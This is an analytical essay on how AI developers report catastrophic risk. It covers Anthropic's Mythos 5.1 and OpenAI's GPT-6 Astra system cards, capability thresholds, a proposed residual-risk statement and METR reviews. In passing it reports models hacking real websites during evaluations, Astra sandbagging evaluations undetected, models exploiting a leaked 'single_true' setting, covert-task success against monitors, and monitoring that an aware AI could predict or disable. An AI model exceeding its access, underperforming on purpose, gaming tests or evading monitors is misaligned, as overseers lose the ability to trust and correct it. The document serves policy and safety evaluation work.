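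Conservative treatment is a decision about safeguards that the company can make without settling how dangerous the model is. This works well as long as the safeguards are strong enough, however far beyond the threshold the model might be. For Mythos 5.1, the safeguards include real-time filters, payments to people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic believes that these safeguards make the risk "low, but still not negligible".

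The CB-2 finding is different because Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the threshold. A model would cross CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. The scarcity of these experts is now the main barrier to novel weapons. There is evidence both for and against Anthropic's judgement.

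Mythos 5.1 did very well on the automated tests for CB-2. In one, it had to predict and design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Its predictions beat the 90th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and its designs beat the 75th. It also outperformed a standard program at predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble. Anthropic describes both abilities as necessary but insufficient for the dangerous work, so passing these tests doesn't show that the model has crossed the CB-2 threshold.

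An exercise with human participants matched the threshold's wording more closely. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise both think the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. This is worrying, though there were only five teams, and a good plan may not work in practice.

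The finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short therefore rests mainly on weaknesses that experts noticed. Besides poor ideas and judgement, they found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often than other users. This makes the weaknesses less reassuring for CB-2 than for CB-1, because a well-resourced team would probably include competent scientists, even if it lacked a world-leading one.

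The reviewers also mostly used an earlier version without refusals. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version and acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence. A test version that performs worse than the final model makes the final model look safer than it is.

The September finding also isn't directly comparable with February's. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors developing novel weapons. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a scarce specialist, which is a much weaker claim. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Such a model might well provide uplift to a capable team without reaching CB-2. thezvi accepts replacing scarce experts as a reasonable main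 scenario but worries about considering only that route. A team stuck on one problem might need just a single good answer, not a replacement for a specialist.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Misalignment roughly means that a model acts in ways its developers or users would object to if they fully understood them. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk to "low" in August because of disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but it had become less certain of them.

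According to thezvi, models had open internet access on 141,006 occasions when Anthropic hadn't intended it, and they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Much of the case for a very low risk assumes that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. The incidents weaken that assumption, so raising the rating seems right even if none of them was close to a catastrophe.

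In its August report, Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about and misalignment it may have missed. For each kind, it treats the expected harm as the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm the safeguards wouldn't prevent. thezvi agrees that this formula is correct as accounting but doubts that it is useful when nobody can measure the terms.

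The claims also depend on each other. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do something harmful without being noticed. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of the others fail too, so the eight claims protect against error less than they seem to. thezvi spots another problem in the claim about misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model. Anthropic rates this risk as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk can't be "very low" unless it excludes deliberate misalignment.

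In the September card, Anthropic revisits these claims and explains what Mythos 5.1 changes. On LinuxArena, a test of completing covert tasks unnoticed, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. The earlier Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both conditions, but against the weaker monitor Anthropic used then. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 isn't significantly better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it came out. A sceptic could use the card's own figures to reply that 22% is clearly more than 15%, even with the better monitor.

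For automated research, Anthropic says what result would change its mind. Its CoBench test measures how often a model can find the causes of technical problems that the company's engineers have solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to thezvi, the August report gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2. Readers can follow progress towards 85% in later reports, although a model could speed up research long before it could replace the staff.

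The other half of the evidence is harder to follow. Anthropic also checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and says it hasn't seen one. But it removed many of the indicators from the public report because they are sensitive, and it warns that the indicators would be slow to show a recent acceleration. Even the February rating of "very low" for this threat was open to dispute, since METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

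### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's wording about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities became much firmer in less than a month. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later, and the opening of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

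"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI's evidence did not show that Astra was below the threshold, much as Anthropic can't show that its models are below CB-1. The phrase was still useful because OpenAI acted on it. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI then settled its question in 25 days, while Anthropic has left the CB-1 question open since May 2025. One reason is that success is much easier to check in cybersecurity. Testers can run a program that breaks into a browser on their own machines to see whether it works, but nobody can test a biological weapon that way.

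The evidence for Astra's Critical rating began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because the flaws were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

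The published tests cover only a few kinds of software, so OpenAI had to judge whether the results extended to the "many" hardened systems in its threshold. If it was wrong, it required more protection than necessary, which is the safer mistake. AISI's later result, in which Astra took over a hardened practice network from a single high-level instruction, also supports the rating.

OpenAI is less informative about the risk that remains. It says severe harm could come from malicious people using the model or from the model taking unauthorised actions itself, then states that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is the wording of the company's own condition for release, so readers learn that Astra met the condition, but not by how much or what sort of attack would be most likely to succeed anyway.

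According to the announcement, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). This isn't an estimate of residual risk, since OpenAI chose difficult prompts and has other filters behind the refusals. To judge what "sufficiently" means, readers would need a similar figure for all the safeguards together.

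The other number concerns unauthorised actions. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. The text of the announcement doesn't give the number of runs, which readers need to work out how high Astra's true rate might be. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caveat in its change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Dated corrections like this are good practice because readers can see which claims the company has since qualified.

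### Pass marks in OpenAI's biology tests

For its higher biology threshold, OpenAI bases its argument on Astra's low scores, which is the opposite of what it does in cybersecurity. OpenAI calls the tests proxies for biological design work that could be misused. They mostly use unpublished laboratory data, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
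|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a harmless virus assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain viruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, but the thresholds are tentative. OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult" for the last three, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

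On the virus-shell test, Anthropic and OpenAI can report opposite results for models that both beat the comparison program, because the companies set different thresholds. Both use a version of the test from Dyno Therapeutics and compare their models with the same freely available program. Anthropic counts a result as notable if the model beats the program, which Mythos 5.1 did. Astra easily beat OpenAI's baseline version of the program, which scores 0.288, but fell below OpenAI's threshold, which is more than twice that score. The higher threshold may be justified because OpenAI gives its model thousands of labelled examples, while Anthropic's main version of the test gives none. Still, a reader who saw only "above" and "below" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model is more capable.

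OpenAI openly reports tests that didn't work, and it is retiring one in which the model had to pick out proteins that bind to a target. The test was meant to hide how many of the five candidates were correct, but some versions of the model inferred the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". Astra scored 0% on this test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, which makes it doubtful that the score tracks general ability in biology.

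OpenAI also reports one score with and without an adjustment for refusals. On questions about laboratory errors that depend on hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 48.4% unadjusted and 63.5% adjusted. If the adjustment leaves out the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions and could have scored anywhere from 48% to 72% had it answered them all. That whole range is above the threshold of 36.4%, so the refusals don't affect the conclusion here, though they could on a test where the model scored just below the threshold.

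A low score may also reflect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers push it to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen this mainly in tests where it told the model to do so, so it isn't evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests. But a check that finds no underperformance is now a weaker defence of a low score.

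### Comparing the two companies

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker, and what is the harm? | Fairly specific for weapons; for cyberattacks, defined by what the model can do | Defined mainly by what the model can do, plus two broad routes to harm |
| Do the tests match the steps? | Matched to thresholds for weapons, not to steps | Grouped by threshold, and partly by skill |
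| What can't the tests show? | Detailed, including errors that favour the model | Detailed, test by test |
| How much risk remains? | Verbal ratings, with probability ranges for novel weapons in August | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Even when the two companies use the same test, their numbers may not be comparable. Both ran ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress on each flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 points per attempt, or 74% of the maximum. OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts produces a complete attack, and Astra scored 100%. Astra may well be better, but some of the difference comes from counting the best attempt instead of the average.

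Neither company's top cyber category fits the extortion case well. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, partly because it hasn't yet seen the model develop new kinds of attack. The extortion group needs help only with known techniques against a company with few security staff, and a member can step in when the model gets stuck. Anthropic's lower tier describes almost exactly that kind of help, so the important threshold for this threat is the one Mythos 5.1 has already crossed.

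When the filters on the public version, Fable 5.1, flag a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. The filters fired consistently in the cyber tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. This is a reasonable claim about marginal risk, provided that the filters hold. But it doesn't measure how much Opus 4.8 already helps criminals, which matters to a company worried about extortion.

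Other developers' documents have the same weakness in how they reach their conclusions. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Reflection's report on its planning trial both list doubts, but those doubts had little visible effect on the conclusions. Developers rarely change a published rating because they have become less certain, but Anthropic did so in August when it raised its misalignment rating.

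### The case for reporting less

Some of the missing detail would be dangerous to publish, including weak points in the safeguards as well as the steps towards a weapon. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that its internal monitoring misses some use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict, and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. Anthropic discloses these weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them. That seems about right, since readers can take the weaknesses into account and can see that details have been left out.

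Another good reason to skip a test is that the result may not justify the resources it takes. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It also didn't run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, since recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them and another near-perfect score would have added no information. Long documents also take effort to read. The August risk report runs to 186 pages, and thezvi, who was at first sceptical of these reports, found it hard to get through but was glad that Anthropic had published it.

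The argument that needs the most scrutiny is that a capability matters less if the developer applies the safeguards anyway. Anthropic says that when a model passes a threshold and the safeguards keep the risk low, it may spend less time discussing whether the model really passed. This makes sense for the narrow decision about safeguards, because another month spent on the CB-1 question won't change what Anthropic does if the filters will be on either way.

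But the remaining risk depends on what the model could do without the filters. With the same filters, one model might lead to one extra attack and another to ten, yet both could fall between CB-1 and CB-2 and get the same safeguards and perhaps the same rating. Some people, including the vetted users of Mythos 5.1, also use the model with fewer filters. Filters can also fail altogether, as they did for contractors' traffic in the lapse that The Next Web described.

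A developer that already treats a threshold as crossed can therefore reasonably stop debating whether its model is above it. It should still report how capable each new model is beyond that point, using at least one test that has room for higher scores, and list the tests it dropped and why. This would take a page or two. Without it, readers can't tell whether an unchanged rating means that the risk stayed the same or that the developer stopped measuring it.

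## Writing the statement of residual risk

A developer can replace a vague rating with a one- or two-page statement of residual risk, added to its system card. There the developer would explain how much harm it still expects with the safeguards on, and how much of that estimate depends on steps nobody has tested. No single standard or law discussed here covers everything such a statement needs, so the format below is partly a proposal.

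### Seven parts, in order

1. **Claim and scope.** The developer names the model, the attacker, the harm, the period and the safeguards it assumes are on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, give a usefully specific example of an attacker: a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Nobody could check a claim about "malicious actors" in general.
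2. **Pathways considered and left out.** Each omission needs a reason, so that an outside expert can disagree with it.
3. **Coverage and fidelity.** Every step gets a row with its test, result and grade, including the steps that have no test.
4. **The estimate.** This is a range, or a verbal rating with a published definition.
5. **Safeguards.** The developer reports how each one performed in tests and which users it doesn't apply to.
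6. **Assumptions.** The developer ranks them by how far the estimate would move if they were wrong. In an unranked list of twenty caveats, readers would struggle to find the two that could change the decision.
7. **Reopening.** The developer gives a date for the next assessment and the events that would bring it forward.

Coverage comes before the estimate so that readers see the untested steps before they see a number.

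McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to predict how much a model could improve through tools and elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. The developer can use this forecast to choose the date in part 7, because a statement shouldn't outlast the period its author is willing to forecast.

### Numbers or words

Established risk standards allow both numbers and words for describing risk, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Numbers are easier to compare and combine but can look too precise, while a word such as Anthropic's "low" can cover a 400-fold range.

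A developer can avoid much of this by publishing its estimate as a range and defining each verbal rating by a range. For the extortion case, it might call an added loss of less than $10 million a year "low", $10 million to $100 million "moderate", $100 million to $1 billion "high", and anything above that "very high". If the estimate spans two levels, the rating should name both. The developer should fix the boundaries before testing, or it will be tempted to move them afterwards.

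Some harms don't fit such a scale. Ziosi and colleagues give the examples of discrimination, which is hard to measure, and loss of control of an AI system, for which there is no relevant history. For these harms, a developer could still define its words for levels of risk by the action it would take at each level. "Moderate", for example, might mean that it would release the model only to vetted users.

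The developer also needs a limit to compare the estimate with. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies mostly set their own limits, so the statement should give the limit and the date the company adopted it.

### Before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. The researchers tested two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, which both scored 70–75% on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. When they rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Knowledge scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky. But a reader who saw only o1's refusals wouldn't know how much harm could follow if someone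 got past them.

The calculation for the extortion case needs some care. Suppose filters stop nine in ten groups from getting the model's help. It is tempting to divide the expected loss by ten, which would cut the lower estimate from $160 million a year to $16 million. But a blocked group can still attack without the model. If 200 groups each made ten unaided attempts a year, with the 0.6% chance of success calculated from the individual steps and a loss of $1.5 million per success, they would cause losses of $18 million. Dividing by ten would therefore imply that releasing the model reduces crime. A better estimate adds a tenth of the loss with the model to nine-tenths of the loss without it:

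0.1 × $160 million + 0.9 × $18 million = $32 million

| Expected loss per year | Experts judge the untested steps | Untested steps always succeed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | $18 million | $18 million |
| Model without filters | $160 million | $2.7 billion |
| Model with filters | $32 million | $280 million |
| Added by the model, with filters | $14 million | $260 million |

The developer should publish all four rows. The second row indicates what is at stake if the filters fail, and the last is the risk that the release itself adds.

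### Marginal and absolute risk

Risk "added by the model" can mean risk added to a world without AI or to a world that already has similar models. Developers often prefer the second comparison, which is relevant to a release decision because holding back a model prevents little harm if criminals can use an equally good one. But every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk by this measure while the total risk keeps growing.

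Suppose developers release models in turn, and each model raises the expected annual loss from extortion to 20% above the loss with the best model already available. Each developer can say that its model adds only a fifth to the existing risk. But after twelve releases, the expected loss has grown from $18 million a year to about $160 million (18 × 1.2¹²). McCaslin and colleagues warn that this "ratcheting" effect can occur when developers compare their models only with other models.

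The total can also grow without any of these small steps. If five developers release equally capable models on the same day, and a group needs only one of them, each developer's marginal risk is zero, even though together they raise the expected loss by $142 million.

A comparison with other models can also make a capable model look unremarkable. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models, and the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which favors the model, but comparing it with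 experts still shows much more about its absolute ability than comparing it with other Gemini models.

A statement should give the risk relative to a fixed baseline without AI models, and the risk relative to other available models if the developer has measured it. The second figure depends on what other companies do. If a rival model gets better filters or is withdrawn, the figure rises even though the model being assessed hasn't changed. The developer should reopen the assessment when this happens.

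The statement should also cover all of the developer's models that could help with the same harm, because an attacker can try each of them. If three models have filters that each stop 90% of attempts, and the filters fail independently, an attacker who tries all three gets past at least one 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Adding up different harms is much harder. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on combining, say, financial losses with deaths or violations of rights, or on whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Until such guidance exists, reporting each harm separately is more honest than giving a single total.

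### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM is the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. It has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under STREAM, developers should report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how they elicited the model's performance, how uncertain the results are, and how human experts performed. They should also report any notable disagreements about the results and what evidence would have changed their conclusions.

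Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they assessed. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic has since published one such condition for automated research, the 85% score on CoBench.

Small reporting choices, such as which version of a test to use, can hide an improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

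However, STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are poor. Most of the criteria apply to individual tests, so a developer could describe four tests perfectly and never list the two steps it didn't test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for benchmark results of all kinds. The system collects results from existing sources, flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported each score and whether scores are comparable. Among about 102,000 results, 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually could not check a score against another party's.

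Reuel and colleagues made every field optional because earlier formats that required extensive form-filling had little uptake. This is a sensible way to get more data, but developers can still choose not to disclose an awkward omission. The format also covers a test from design to publication, so it is better suited to documenting existing tests than to reporting missing ones.

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) focuses on process. Ziosi and colleagues report that NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI calls for independent assessors under some conditions and for monitoring after release. NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on managing the misuse of foundation models.

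The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on the estimate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, its safety provisions require developers to estimate each risk in a format such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The estimate can be a qualitative score such as "moderate", or a probability range paired with a range of damage in euros. Developers must also give their reasons for releasing the model.

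The Code's most useful requirement for uncovered risk is a safety margin. A developer comparing a risk with its limit must leave room for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit this margin. They also find no specific guidance on presenting estimates so that readers can see the uncertainty and the different pathways to harm. A developer could therefore use an accepted format and still leave readers unsure what its estimate means.

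### What the law requires in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is binding and has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The act, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), requires large developers to publish a report when they release or substantially modify a frontier model. The report must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, "the results of those assessments" and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report. Large developers also send a state office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months, but these summaries aren't public.

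Under the same law, a developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The rule might encourage vague wording, because "low risk" is hard to prove false. But a developer that publishes its range and assumptions has evidence that its estimate was reasonable, even if the estimate turns out to be wrong.

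The law also helps with the problem of marginal claims. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get something substantially similar "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use this exclusion merely because a competitor's model gives the same answer.

But a developer could comply fully with the law and publish nothing about the extortion threat, which falls outside the law for two reasons. First, a catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Each successful extortion costs $1.8 million, so even losses of $2.7 billion a year wouldn't count. Second, for cyberattacks and extortion, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but here the criminals direct it.

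The definition of a frontier model leaves another gap. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that reaches the same capability with less computing power has no duty to report.

New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In November 2026, California's governor proposed baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, 2026), but neither has been adopted yet.

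### Withholding details without hiding the gap

A detailed table of the steps toward a biological weapon could help an attacker, but a developer can still disclose that a gap exists. For each step it leaves unnamed, it can publish the test's grade (or say that there is no test) and how heavily the conclusion depends on that step.

One way to measure this dependence is to calculate how much the estimate rises if the step always succeeds. In the extortion case, assuming that avoiding defenders always succeeds raises the estimate fivefold (1 ÷ 0.2), and assuming the same for extortion and payment raises it 3.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.3). For a weapons pathway, the developer could write: "We have no test for one step. If it always succeeded, our estimate would rise fivefold. An independent reviewer has seen the details and agrees with this figure."

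Stating that a step was not tested gives an attacker very little, because the developer itself doesn't know whether the model can help with that step. But anyone who reads a prompt that gets past the filters can use it, so the developer should withhold the prompt but publish how often the filters failed.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body. California's law is weaker on this point because its redaction rules don't require developers to show the unredacted report to an outside reviewer. Developers can redact reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for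 five years.

A second California law may supply more reviewers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Whoever the reviewer is, the developer should separate redactions made for safety from those made for commercial reasons, because readers may reasonably accept safety redactions more readily.

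### A sample statement for the extortion case

Here is how the developer could put all this together for an invented model, Model X.

**1. Claim and scope.** With its filters on, Model X, the company's only public model, adds between $14 million and $260 million a year to expected losses from extortion by small criminal groups, compared with a world in which these groups have no AI model. Each group has a handful of people, one decent programmer and some money for tools, and attacks companies with few security staff. The company has not measured the risk relative to other companies' public models. The claim doesn't cover state hackers, better-defended targets or theft of the weights. The risk is moderate to high on the scale the company published before testing, and the upper estimate is below the company's limit of $500 million.

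**2. Pathways.** The company considered attackers who get in through a software flaw, a bought password or a tricked employee. It left out bribing employees, which it thinks groups this small rarely do, and attacking through a supplier's software, which it thinks takes more resources. It will reconsider both for its next model.

**3. Coverage and fidelity.** The tests cover four of the six steps and ten of the eighteen combinations of step and entry route. Fidelity grades run from 0 (no test) to 3 (near-real conditions).

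| Step | Successes | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19 of 20 | 1 | Questions about invented companies |
| First access | 12 of 20 | 3 | Software flaws only |
| Movement through the network | 16 of 20 | 2 | No security staff |
| Avoiding active defenders | Not tested | 0 | No test |
| Theft or encryption of data | 18 of 20 | 2 | Testers marked the important files |
| Extortion and payment | Not tested | 0 | No test |

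**4. Estimate.** A group using the model succeeds in 2.5% of attacks if experts are right about the two untested steps, and in 41% if those steps always succeed. Without the model, a group succeeds in 0.6%. With filters on, the total expected loss is $32 million to $280 million a year, of which $18 million would occur without the model. The number of groups (240 with the model) and their attempts (15 each per year) are judgements, not test results.

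**5. Safeguards.** Filters blocked 90 of 100 attempts by the company's testers to get help with this pathway. The company suspends an account after one blocked attempt. Vetted security firms use the model without these filters, and the estimate excludes misuse of their accounts.

**6. Assumptions that matter most.** Each row changes one assumption and leaves the others as they are.

| Assumption | Alternative | Upper estimate of added loss |
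|---|---|---|
| A suspended group doesn't return | It makes five independent attempts | $1.1 billion |
| Groups make 15 attempts a year | They make 30 | $530 million |
| Test results match true success rates | All four rates are at their upper 95% limits | $460 million |
| The group has to find a software flaw | It can always buy a password | $440 million |

**7. Reopening.** The company will repeat the assessment by March 31, 2027, or sooner if suspended groups return under new accounts, if the filters stop fewer than 85 of 100 attempts, or if a new version or new tools raise success on the practice network above 90%. It is also building a network monitored by a security team. If the model fails all 30 independent attempts there, the upper estimate will fall to about $23 million.

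### The same evidence in a vague statement

The sample gives critics plenty to work with. Two of the four alternatives would put the risk above the company's own limit, so a reader could reasonably argue that its safety margin is too small and that it should find out whether suspended groups return before it releases the model. The company could have avoided that argument by writing this instead:

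> We tested Model X extensively for cyber misuse, including on a realistic practice network. Our tests cover most stages of an attack. With robust safeguards in place, we believe the model poses low risk and offers no significant uplift over existing tools. We will continue to monitor it.

Several of these phrases are too vague to prove false, and "most stages" is literally true.

| Vague phrase | What it conceals |
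|---|---|
| "tested … extensively" | Each test had 20 attempts, and sampling error alone could raise the upper estimate to $460 million |
| "realistic practice network" | Nobody was watching the network |
| "most stages of an attack" | The two missing stages change the estimate seventeenfold |
| "robust safeguards" | The filters miss one attempt in ten, and don't run for some customers |
| "low risk" | The company's own scale makes it moderate to high |
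| "no significant uplift over existing tools" | The company never compared Model X with other public models, and without filters it makes groups at least four times as likely to succeed as they would be with no model |
| "continue to monitor" | No date or event would force a new assessment |

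## Checking the statement from outside and after release

Readers of the detailed statement about Model X can dispute its figures but can't see the test records behind them. An outside reviewer with access to those records can check whether the list of pathways is complete, whether the evidence supports the rating, and whether anything the developer withheld would change that rating. After release, incidents and real misuse add evidence that didn't exist before.

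### What a reviewer can check

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separately rates whether Anthropic gave enough information for each major claim, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. A claim can therefore get a low rating for reasoning even though the reviewers think it is true.

METR also compared the full report with the public version. It asked what kind of material Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed with Anthropic. The last question matters most to readers who see only the public version. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers know the rest of the text is intact.

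Completeness is much harder to check, because a reviewer can overlook the same pathway as the developer. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, based on eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. thezvi disagrees, partly because a developer has already prepared for the dangers on its own list, so ruling those out is weak evidence about the dangers it didn't think of. A reviewer could reduce this problem by writing a list of pathways before reading the developer's, then checking whether either list covers recent incidents.

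### A correct conclusion with weak support

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field as very low. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

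METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 0.1%.

The survey's framing may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was a main input on ruling a higher capability level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried that staff might be bad at such estimates, because its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt similar surveys.

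Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Three thought the model could probably replace a researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But because Anthropic followed up only on the high answers, the number of high answers could only fall. Some of the other eleven might have misread the question too.

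One of the five never directly gave the lowest answer, but Anthropic counted that person as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

Even with a perfect survey, the argument would have been incomplete, because Anthropic had considered only full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments, engineering and analysis while people chose the direction of research. If choosing directions took a tenth of researchers' time and AI did the rest almost instantly, the same staff could do up to ten times as much work, given enough computing power. Anthropic also treated AI research as an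 early proxy for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had by then used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a relevant field. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report.

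A rating can be correct, because the risk really is that low, without being supported by the evidence. Evidence supports a rating if it would probably have been different had the risk been higher, and the survey does not meet that standard. This matters even when the rating is correct, because a developer will use the same method on its next model. The missing evidence for Opus 4.6 came after release, too late to inform the release decision, and public use will never provide it for an internal model such as Model 2.

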